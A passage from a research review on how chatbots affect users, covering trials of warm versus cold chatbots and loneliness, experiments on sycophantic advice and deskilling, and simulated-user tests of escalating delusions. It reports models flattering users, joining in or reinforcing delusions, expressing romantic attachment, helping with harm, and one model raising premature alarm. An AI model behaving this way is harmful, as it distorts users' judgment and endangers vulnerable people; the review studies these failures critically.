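Participants could also choose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took a little time, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who didn't. In a separate trial, described below, people had only one conversation before the same choice. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that around 28% did so after one conversation. Warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, because many people with the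 coldest version also said goodbye, and 16% of them felt worse for having done it.

After a month, people with warm versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) had the strongest effect on this measure and on most measures of appeal and attachment. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because a program that talks about its lived experience is unsettling. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical 2025 release corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. Making such a model somewhat warmer would move it towards the setting at which people generally became most attached.

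To look for a minority who were becoming dependent, the researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. In total, 23% wanted it more while liking it less, but about 25% would show this pattern if both trends rose or fell at random. Comparing groups is more informative, because chance trends should affect every group alike. For every 23 people who had a warm version rather than a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When people had both a warm version and emotional conversations, it was one extra person in every 11. The pattern is useful as a sign of which designs to worry about, but Kirk and colleagues call it "dependency formation", which is premature for people who agreed a little more each week that they were sad to stop.

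None of this measurably improved people's lives. The average difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was zero, and the margin of error ruled out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Social health, a combined measure of loneliness and contact with other people, did not differ significantly either. Memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising given how often lawsuits blame it. However, many people thought a warm chatbot remembered them even when it had no memory, and a memory of a month of short chats contains much less than the chat logs in the lawsuits.

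### What a one-session test would have found

A company that tested these versions in a single session would have had good reason to release a warm one, because people would have enjoyed the warm versions more and left in a better mood. The company would also have found emotional conversations more engaging than political ones, but that difference disappeared when the researchers averaged over the whole month.

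Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial to check how much a single session can reveal. In it, 1,506 other people had only one conversation session and answered a survey about a month later. The engagement ratings in this table come from the first and last conversations of the four-week trial, and the other figures compare the two trials.

| Effect of warm versions compared with cold | After one session | After four weeks |
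|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 11 points higher | 4 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | No significant effect (1.3 points) | 5.8 points higher |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | No significant effect (0.9 points) | 4.9 points higher |
| Emotional and social health | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The table makes a good but imperfect case for longer tests. People in the four-week trial answered the final questions just after a conversation, while people in the single-session trial answered most of them a month after theirs. An effect that appeared after one conversation and wore off within a week would produce the same table. The goodbye choice avoids this problem because both groups made it right after talking to the chatbot. Warmth had no detectable effect on goodbyes after one session but a significant, though uneven, effect after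 four weeks, which supports the view that repetition matters.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial. Comparisons between warm and cold versions within each trial are still sound, but differences in results between the two trials could reflect differences in who signed up.

### A month of daily personal conversations in France

Both of these trials mostly compared one chatbot with another, so they would have found no difference if every version had made people equally lonely. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) examined what happens when people start having personal conversations with AI at all.

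The trial involved 12,365 French adults. Half were asked to talk with a chatbot of their choice at least once a day for 28 days about personal matters, such as their feelings, goals or worries. The other half carried on as usual, which could include using AI. The researchers did not see the conversations.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that, at the end of the trial, people in the conversation group were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, yet they rated the conversations as pleasant. The dinners are especially informative because a gloomy mood can change how people rate their friendships more easily than how many dinners they remember eating alone.

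It helps that the researchers allowed for both benefit and harm. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), written before the trial, predicted that talking to an AI might help people make sense of their problems and bring them closer to others, or might make them brood and take the place of human company. They also planned to correct for the number of outcomes they tested, since testing many makes a chance finding more likely.

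The paper's abstract and Osmonbekov report only the direction of the effects, not their size. According to the plan, even a somewhat smaller trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A change of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd, which she would probably never notice. The "consistently adverse" effects could therefore be too small to worry any individual, or they could be larger.

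The effect on people who had the conversations is probably larger than the published average. The researchers planned to compare people by assigned group, even if they ignored the instruction. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the average effect smaller. If half the group followed the instruction and it lowered their life satisfaction by 0.2 points, the average for the whole group would fall by only 0.1 points.

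A more serious problem is that the comparison group had no daily task. Writing about your worries in a notebook every day for a month might also make you feel worse. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this some support, since participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who argued about UK policy with the same chatbots. Part of the harm in France could therefore have come from the subject of the conversations. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the chatbot, Fréget and colleagues would have needed a third group who kept a diary about the same subjects.

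### Word games, journals and strangers

Two smaller trials gave the comparison group something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed effects as small as those the French trial was designed to detect.

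People in the chatbot group who saw Replika as more human-like also reported that it had a greater impact, whether helpful or harmful, on their relationships with family and friends. This is only a correlation, because nobody was assigned to see Replika as human-like. People who take Replika seriously for other reasons might both see it as more human-like and report a greater impact. Guingrich and Graziano think that a desire for company leads people to see the chatbot as human-like, which in turn gives it more influence. That is plausible, but testing it would require a trial that varies how human-like the chatbot seems.

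In a two-week trial, 296 first-semester university students either texted a chatbot, texted a random fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot, which the researchers designed as an ideal supportive friend called Sam, did no better than the journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students responded with empathy more often to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that looking after someone else is part of what makes people feel less lonely.

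Sam didn't harm the students in this trial, and they felt less negative after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. They also showed no special craving for it. When the study ended, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep going, followed by those with the chatbot. But a company that offered students Sam instead of an introduction to another student would have deprived them of most of the benefit, even if the chatbot did no direct harm.

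### Why companions seem to reduce loneliness in other studies

The best-known result showing a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), some of whom later studied manipulative farewells. A single session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week, compared with a control condition. People also underestimated how much it would help.

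| Trial | Length | Compared with | Loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | A control condition | Less lonely |
| UBC | 14 days | A human peer, or a journal | No less lonely than with a journal, and worse than with a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Other modes and topics | No significant difference |
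| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier and less satisfied |

The results seem to get worse as the trials get longer, but the comparison group also differs between rows, so we can't tell from the table whether length is the reason. For example, a chatbot might easily be better than an evening with nothing to do but worse than texting another student.

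The timing of the questions probably explains more of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness just before and after people talked to the chatbot, so they captured short-term relief. In the other trials, participants answered questions about their lives in general, sometimes weeks after starting. These measures can easily differ. Sam improved students' mood without making them less lonely, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions lifted people's mood after a conversation by a little less each time. French participants enjoyed conversations that apparently left them lonelier. If chatbots reliably make people feel better for an hour but have no effect over a month, that could explain every result in the table except the harm in the French trial.

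A trial's length still matters for some effects. If the trends that Kirk and colleagues found were steady, the warm versions would still have led by nearly 10 points after the first five conversations, so a week-long trial would have missed most of the decline in their appeal.

Participants in all the trials used AI assistants much less than the people in the lawsuits did. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Adam Raine's parents allege that by March 2025 he was using it for more than two and a half hours every day. The trials can't rule out serious effects from several hours of daily use, and extrapolating from five minutes a day would be a guess.

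Finally, the trials required conversations that many participants would not otherwise have had. Someone who finds a daily chat about her feelings tiresome would normally stop, but a participant who wants to be paid might carry on. People who choose to confide in a chatbot might get more out of it, but they might also be most at risk of depending on it.

### The people these trials leave out

The trials tested adults, mostly volunteers from paid survey panels, who could keep to a daily routine for weeks. We can learn little from them about 14-year-olds such as Sewell Setzer III. People in the middle of a psychotic episode are also unlikely to sign up, pass an attention check and return every weekday. Researchers who noticed a participant becoming delusional would have to step in to protect them, which would end the observation at the stage where the events alleged in the lawsuits become most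 worrying.

Another gap in the evidence concerns very isolated people, who might benefit from a companion. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on both the student trial and the four-country survey, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that elderly people with fewer chances might find a companion more valuable. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in China in which students with severe loneliness who used Replika became less lonely over one, three and five months than students who received standard psychological support. If that result holds up, the average effect in a general population could be a poor guide to the effect on the people who most want a companion.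 The French trial is large enough to help, and its researchers planned to compare people who were lonely at the start with people who weren't.

Researchers could include heavy users by recruiting people who already spend four hours a day with a chatbot, since it would be unethical to ask volunteers to start doing so. They could randomly ask half of them to cut down for a month. They could also leave everyone's hours unchanged and randomly give half of them a less warm version without telling them, provided everyone had consented to the experiment in advance. If the heavy use was harming them, the people who cut down or got the less warm version should be less lonely than the rest at the end of the month.

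## Experiments and field studies on users' judgment and skills

The trials on loneliness measured how people felt, not their ability to think through a problem without a chatbot. Other researchers have tested that ability more directly, though often in a single session.

### What eroded judgment can mean

The phrase covers three different problems, all of which could affect the new manager who consults a chatbot about her staff.

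She might accept wrong answers, such as how much notice she must give someone she dismisses. Researchers can measure this by including errors in an AI's suggestions and counting how many people accept them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Only after the last session did participants do a task in which an AI suggested new uses for a household item, some of them impossible. The researchers could therefore compare different chatbots, but couldn't tell whether people had become less careful during the week.

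A user might lose a skill, such as writing tactful emails, through disuse. To measure this, researchers need to test users without the AI assistant before and after a period of use. A user can also fail to learn a skill. Researchers can measure this by teaching some people with AI and others without it, then testing everyone without it.

Finally, she might hand over personal or moral decisions, such as whether to apologise to her colleague. These rarely have an agreed right answer, so researchers ask people what they intend to do, whether they followed the chatbot's advice, or whether they regret it. Anthropic's study of real conversations, for example, counted users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

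### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma posted to a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

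After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points, or about 10%. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined dilemmas, flattery reduced willingness to repair by more, 21% and 28%, perhaps because people hold weaker views about a quarrel they never had.

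In one experiment, participants who believed that a person had written a reply trusted it more than those who believed the same reply came from an AI, but flattery affected both groups' judgment about equally. A label reminding users that they are talking to a machine might therefore do little to protect them.

The live experiment doesn't show that people's judgment got worse, because nobody established who was right in their real conflicts. It also compared the flattering chatbot with one that criticized what people had done, so the groups could have differed because criticism made people more apologetic, not because flattery made them less so.

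*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with one that challenged users and a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. People who had used the flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than those who had used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who had used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

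This suggests that much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism in the comparison group. That isn't certain, because Cheng and colleagues also noticed that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If Ibrahim's participants did the same, the neutral chatbot was mildly flattering too, and its effects would be similar to those of the flattering chatbot.

The comparison with criticism still matters when people choose whom to consult. Cheng and colleagues found that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did across 11 models. It also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts where readers had not. A manager who asks a chatbot instead of a blunt friend may miss criticism that would have changed her mind, even if the chatbot's praise has no effect on her.

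### Three weeks of flattery

The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best test so far of whether flattery gradually weakens judgment. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

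The flattered users' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if flattery gradually made people overconfident. At the end, the flattering and neutral groups had almost identical scores for intellectual humility, which is roughly a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. With about 340 people in each group, a difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations is unlikely. These results count against a rapid build-up of overconfidence in typical users, but they provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. The chatbots also had no memory of earlier conversations.

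The flattering group was, however, less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. People in the flattering group also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family, a shift like the one in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, though they spent no less time with other people. If flattery harms judgment over months, it may do so more by making people less interested in anyone who would disagree with them than by making them more confident.

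### Following a chatbot's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) studied whether people act on what a chatbot tells them. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. This suggests that part of the higher figure reflects a general willingness to try suggestions, or to report having tried them. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice. Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby did, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

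Most people counted in the 75.6% figure were probably following reasonable advice, because the researchers screened the chatbot's replies and blocked the few that looked harmful (0.09% of the total). The figure is therefore not evidence of weak judgment. Testing people's judgment would require varying the quality of the advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues that did this with moral advice, and people seldom adopted advice that came with bad reasons. That is encouraging, though a fluent chatbot can usually give a plausible reason for bad advice.

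### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine and doesn't involve chatbots. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

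In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and three months after AI came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

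A before-and-after design compares doctors with themselves, so differences in talent between doctors can't explain the result, as long as each doctor does a similar share of the examinations in both periods. Anything else that changed between the periods could explain it. For example, doctors might have hurried if the clinics became busier. The mix of patients also makes a large difference. In a Norwegian study, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, if 15 of every 100 patients had bowel disease instead of being there for a check-up, detection would fall by six percentage points with no loss of skill.

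A change that large would be hard to overlook, and the Polish drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Adjustment can't cover what nobody recorded, though. It would help to have figures from similar clinics that didn't adopt AI:

effect of AI = change at clinics with AI − change at clinics without it

If detection had also fallen by four points at the other clinics, AI could account for only two points of the Polish drop.

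The Norwegian study, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. These are the shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
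| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Almost all of the improvement that the inexperienced doctors seemed to keep after losing the AI vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations after the AI was removed, which raised the group's average.

Neither group became significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a real loss could have gone unnoticed. These doctors detected no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may not have relied on it much, in which case their skill would have been unlikely to fade.

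Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if doctors become less watchful while they routinely use AI and recover afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but their study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, covered only six doctors.

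### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from Anthropic, tested learning directly. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with a programming library that none of them knew. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone on their understanding. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

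Engineers' scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. However, the engineers chose how to use it, and those keener to learn may have asked more questions.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved some logic puzzles alone, then some with AI help available on request, then more alone. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People asked more often when help was cheaper, so making an assistant easier to reach might reduce how much people learn, at least in the short term.

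Much longer records come from Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 of its users between 2018 and 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper attributes this exception to elite competitions selecting people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. AI may not have caused the slower growth among other users, because those who were losing interest might have both practised less and turned to AI more.

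These studies differ greatly in how much change they could have observed:

| Study | Length | Could it observe a change over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One session | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, follow-up at 2–3 weeks | Only the after-effects of one conversation |
| Shen and Tamkin | One session | No, only a difference in learning |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | One short experiment | Only short-term change |
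| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Yes for attitudes, no for accepting impossible suggestions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Yes |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 6 months | Yes |
| Pedersen and colleagues | More than 3 years | Yes |
| *When the Scaffold Stays On* | Up to 7 years | Yes |

None of the studies that lasted for months tested personal judgment, and none of the longer ones randomly assigned people to use AI or go without. The claim that months of chatbot use erode judgment is therefore still mostly an inference from short experiments and from studies of other kinds of AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the available data mostly record what people achieve with their tools, so a loss of skill could stay hidden for a long time. It doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

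### When relying on a tool is reasonable

People who use calculators get worse at long division, and few of them mind. Relying on a tool is rational if it gives better results than working alone, and some skills are no longer worth the practice needed to keep them.

This is a serious objection to treating every lost skill as a harm. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that randomized trials consistently show higher adenoma detection while AI is in use. Suppose that AI raised a doctor's rate from 28.4% to 34%, but her rate without it fell to 22.4%, as in Poland. If AI were available in a share p of her examinations, her overall rate would be

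34% × p + 22.4% × (1 − p).

This exceeds the original 28.4% when p is above about 0.52, so her patients as a group would be better off if the AI worked in more than about half of her examinations, even though she had become worse without it. If AI gave her no advantage, as with the experienced Norwegian doctors, there would be no gain to offset her lost skill.

The objection is weaker when the lost skill is the one a person needs to check the tool. A programmer can get by without remembering a library's commands, but if she can't find errors in code, she won't notice when the AI makes one. The objection is even weaker for personal advice from a flattering chatbot, because asking a chatbot that usually takes your side isn't a good way to find out whether you are wrong.

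A loss of skill is a harm if people get worse results when the tool is wrong or missing and this happens often enough to matter. For personal decisions, a better sign of harm is that people later regret what they did. Everyone regrets some decisions, so researchers would have to compare how often people regret decisions made with and without a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues asked whether following the chatbot's advice had made people feel better, but people can feel better after a decision they will regret a year later.

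A measure of regret would also miss the people whom flattery affected most, since they may never come to think they were wrong. In the manager's case, it would make sense to ask her colleague as well.

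## Tests with simulated users over long conversations

A simulated user can't be harmed, so researchers can take a test conversation much further into a delusion than they ethically could with a volunteer. They can also run these tests before a model is released and repeat them for every new version.

### How a simulated-user test works

To test how a model would treat the man with the grey car, a tester first writes a persona who lives alone, sleeps badly and has begun to notice the car. She then decides who will write his messages, how many he will send, and how much of his earlier messages and its replies the model can read. Most tests keep the whole conversation in the context window. To imitate someone who opens a new chat every evening, she would have to add stored memory. Finally, a person or another language model scores the replies.

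The man's messages can come from a fixed script or from a second model that adapts to the chatbot's replies. A script makes chatbots easy to compare because each one receives the same messages. But the scripted message on day 6 will be the same even if the chatbot gave the man a good reason on day 5 to think the car belongs to a neighbour. An adaptive user can change his mind or become more convinced, so only this method can show the feedback loop between beliefs and replies. The drawback is that each chatbot then has a different conversation, and one may do worse because its simulated user happened to say stranger things.

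*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines the two methods. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user and adapts to each reply, but it has to pursue set objectives at particular turns. The benchmark's conversations last at most six turns, which is very short for studying harms that take weeks to appear.

Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, a forerunner of the longer tests, in 2025. A language model scored its simulated conversations for nine kinds of behaviour. According to Moore and colleagues, every model Paech tested reinforced delusions.

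### Thirty messages in thirty days

Sterna, Dzudic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, wrote a fixed script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The user starts out tired and stressed and asks whether companies might be tracking his data. By the middle of the month, he suspects that algorithms are controlling the opinions of his friends and colleagues. From day 21 he wonders whether the chatbot is special, and by day 30 he is convinced that it is on his side. The researchers sent the script to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day instead of answering, which left 449 replies.

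Four psychology students rated each reply from 1 to 4. A 1 meant that the model treated the message as an ordinary question about technology, and a 4 meant that it consistently treated the user's state of mind as the main problem. At 3, it had begun to describe his thoughts in clinical terms. The researchers identified four trajectories, which two of the models didn't fit:

| Trajectory | Models | First clinical reply | Days with advice to step away from chatbots |
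|---|---|---|---|
| Premature alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Late and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Joining in the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| None of the four | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 5 and 6 | 23 and 24 |

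On day 3, the user says only that he slept badly and kept thinking about being watched. Sterna and colleagues argue that sending him away at that point wastes a chance to calm and inform him. The GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but presented themselves as his helper, even after he made the chatbot part of his delusion. The four models that joined in the delusion offered more emotional support as he got worse, but never treated his beliefs as a sign of illness.

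Premature alarm and good judgment were only two or three days apart. A model that told every user to see a psychiatrist would have given the earliest clinical reply, and the test could not have counted its false alarms because it had no second user who was merely stressed and stayed that way.

The late group's timing is also ambiguous. All six models first responded in clinical terms between days 21 and 26, just as the user started asking whether the chatbot was special or self-aware. They may have been reacting to that subject regardless of the earlier conversation. Sending the day-22 message to a fresh copy of each model would help settle this. Running the script several times would also help, since each model went through it only once and might start responding in clinical terms on a different day in a second run.

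### One model on day 1 and over the month

GPT-4o's results show what a short test can miss. A tester who sent only the first message would have passed the model, because it gave a factual answer to a sensible question about privacy. The tester would also have passed the other 14 models, because none of them gave a clinical reply on day 1, when none was warranted.

Over the whole month, GPT-4o's record looks like this:

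| Measure | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|
| Days on which it treated the message as an ordinary question | 18 of 30 |
| First clinical reply | Day 22 |
| Start of a stable clinical response | Day 25 |
| Days with advice to step away from chatbots | 1 (day 28) |

An answer that is right on day 1 can be wrong later. On day 19, the user suggested that people who denied the manipulation might have been conditioned to deny it. He would then count any disagreement as proof, so no evidence could change his mind. GPT-4o still hadn't raised the possibility that he was unwell, while Claude Opus 4.5 had first done so two weeks earlier.

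A one-day test would have given the same result for all 15 models. Four had given a clinical reply after a week, five by day 14, and eleven by day 30. A two-week test would have grouped Claude Opus 4.1, which changed abruptly on day 21, with models that never changed.

### Replaying real conversations

For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues used real messages rather than a script of what its author imagines a deluded person would write. The messages came from 18 of the 19 people whose chat logs they had already studied. They selected 589 excerpts, typically about 20 messages long. At each of the user's messages, a new model read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, claiming that the user's ideas had grand significance, expressing romantic interest and discouraging self-harm.

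The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba. These are some of the results, as shares of the replies scored:

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Romantic or friendly attachment | Helping with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, answering again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
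| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

The first row makes the others look better than they should, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would be an improvement. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when it answered again. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 15.6% with GPT-4o's 50.3%, and the improvement is still large. However, the test may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in real products, because the original products may have had stored memory and company instructions that the replay left out.

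Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed attachment in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A small Qwen model had the lowest rate of sycophancy (9.9%) but discouraged self-harm or violence only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Longer histories made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A model might be copying bad replies in the longer history, so the researchers also adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. After that adjustment, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Sycophancy didn't clearly change.

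Each test continued from the original log, so the new replies never became part of the conversation. DelusionEval therefore can't show whether a model would have encouraged the delusion from the start, or whether a better reply would have changed the user's next message. The companies' tests that start partway through a conversation have the same limitations.

### Simulated users based on Reddit posts

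In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) created simulated users that could react to a chatbot's replies. For each one, they gave GPT-5-nano five posts by a Reddit user and told it to write in that person's style. One group imitated people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about topics such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. A comparison group imitated people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each simulated user talked with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns, while a classifier scored from 0 to 1 how closely the language resembled delusion-related posts.

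With GPT-5, the first group's score averaged 0.75 and rose by 0.021 per turn, while the comparison group's averaged 0.37 and fell by 0.013 per turn. The first group's score can't have risen steadily over all 34 turns, because a straight line with that average and slope would end at about 1.10, above the top of the scale.

The score may also partly reflect a post's topic, because the classifier learned from posts that the researchers had sorted mainly by forum. Someone who often writes about feeling unreal would score highly even if he knew it was only a feeling. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that two language models in conversation may reinforce each other in ways that a person and a chatbot would not.

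A second experiment gives better evidence that the chatbot affects the user's score. When the researchers told GPT-5 the current score at every turn, the score fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising. The simulated users worked as before, so the change must have come from the chatbot's replies, though these may have lowered the score partly by changing the subject.

### From 18 cases to 2,160 scenarios

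Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, making 2,160 scenarios. It then wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how each condition progresses. Four models replied, producing 157,054 turns in total.

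A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely, and rated 37% of replies as making it more likely. GPT-5 did best, with helpful replies about 87% of the time, and Euryale, a model popular for role-play, did worst, at about 26%. The models generally handled explicit crises better than early warning signs. GPT-5's share of helpful replies, for example, rose from 76.4% in the first stage to 93.0% in the fourth.

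That pattern matters for slow-emerging harms because a good reply could help most in the early stages. But the judge's scores may exaggerate it. In one scenario, a young girl tells the chatbot, "You're my secret best friend, okay?" A friendly answer might look harmless to anyone who reads only that exchange. The judge, GPT-5-mini, was also given a description of the scenario, including how badly it would turn out, but not the earlier conversation. Some early replies may therefore have received low scores only because of that description.

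The girl also gets worse whatever the chatbot replies, because GPT-5 wrote her messages in advance. A rating of "worsens" is therefore the judge's prediction, not an observed change. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues may also have favoured GPT-5 by using it to write the messages and a related model to judge the replies, though probably not by 60 percentage points.

### How simulated users differ from people

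Real users interrupt, misunderstand, lose patience and change the subject. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 practical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, and the AI assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. Choosing a more capable model to play the user didn't necessarily help. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and also found that simulated users tended to leave out the friction of real users.

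Both studies involved practical tasks, where a cooperative user makes the assistant look good. In a test of delusions, an agreeable simulated user could bias the results in either direction. He might accept the chatbot's first suggestion to see a doctor, which would make the model look safer than it is, or its first hint of a conspiracy, which would make it look more dangerous. Superficial realism may matter less. In a small check for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, editing how the simulated user typed made almost no difference to the number of failures found (19 of 36 with the edits and 18 of 36 without).

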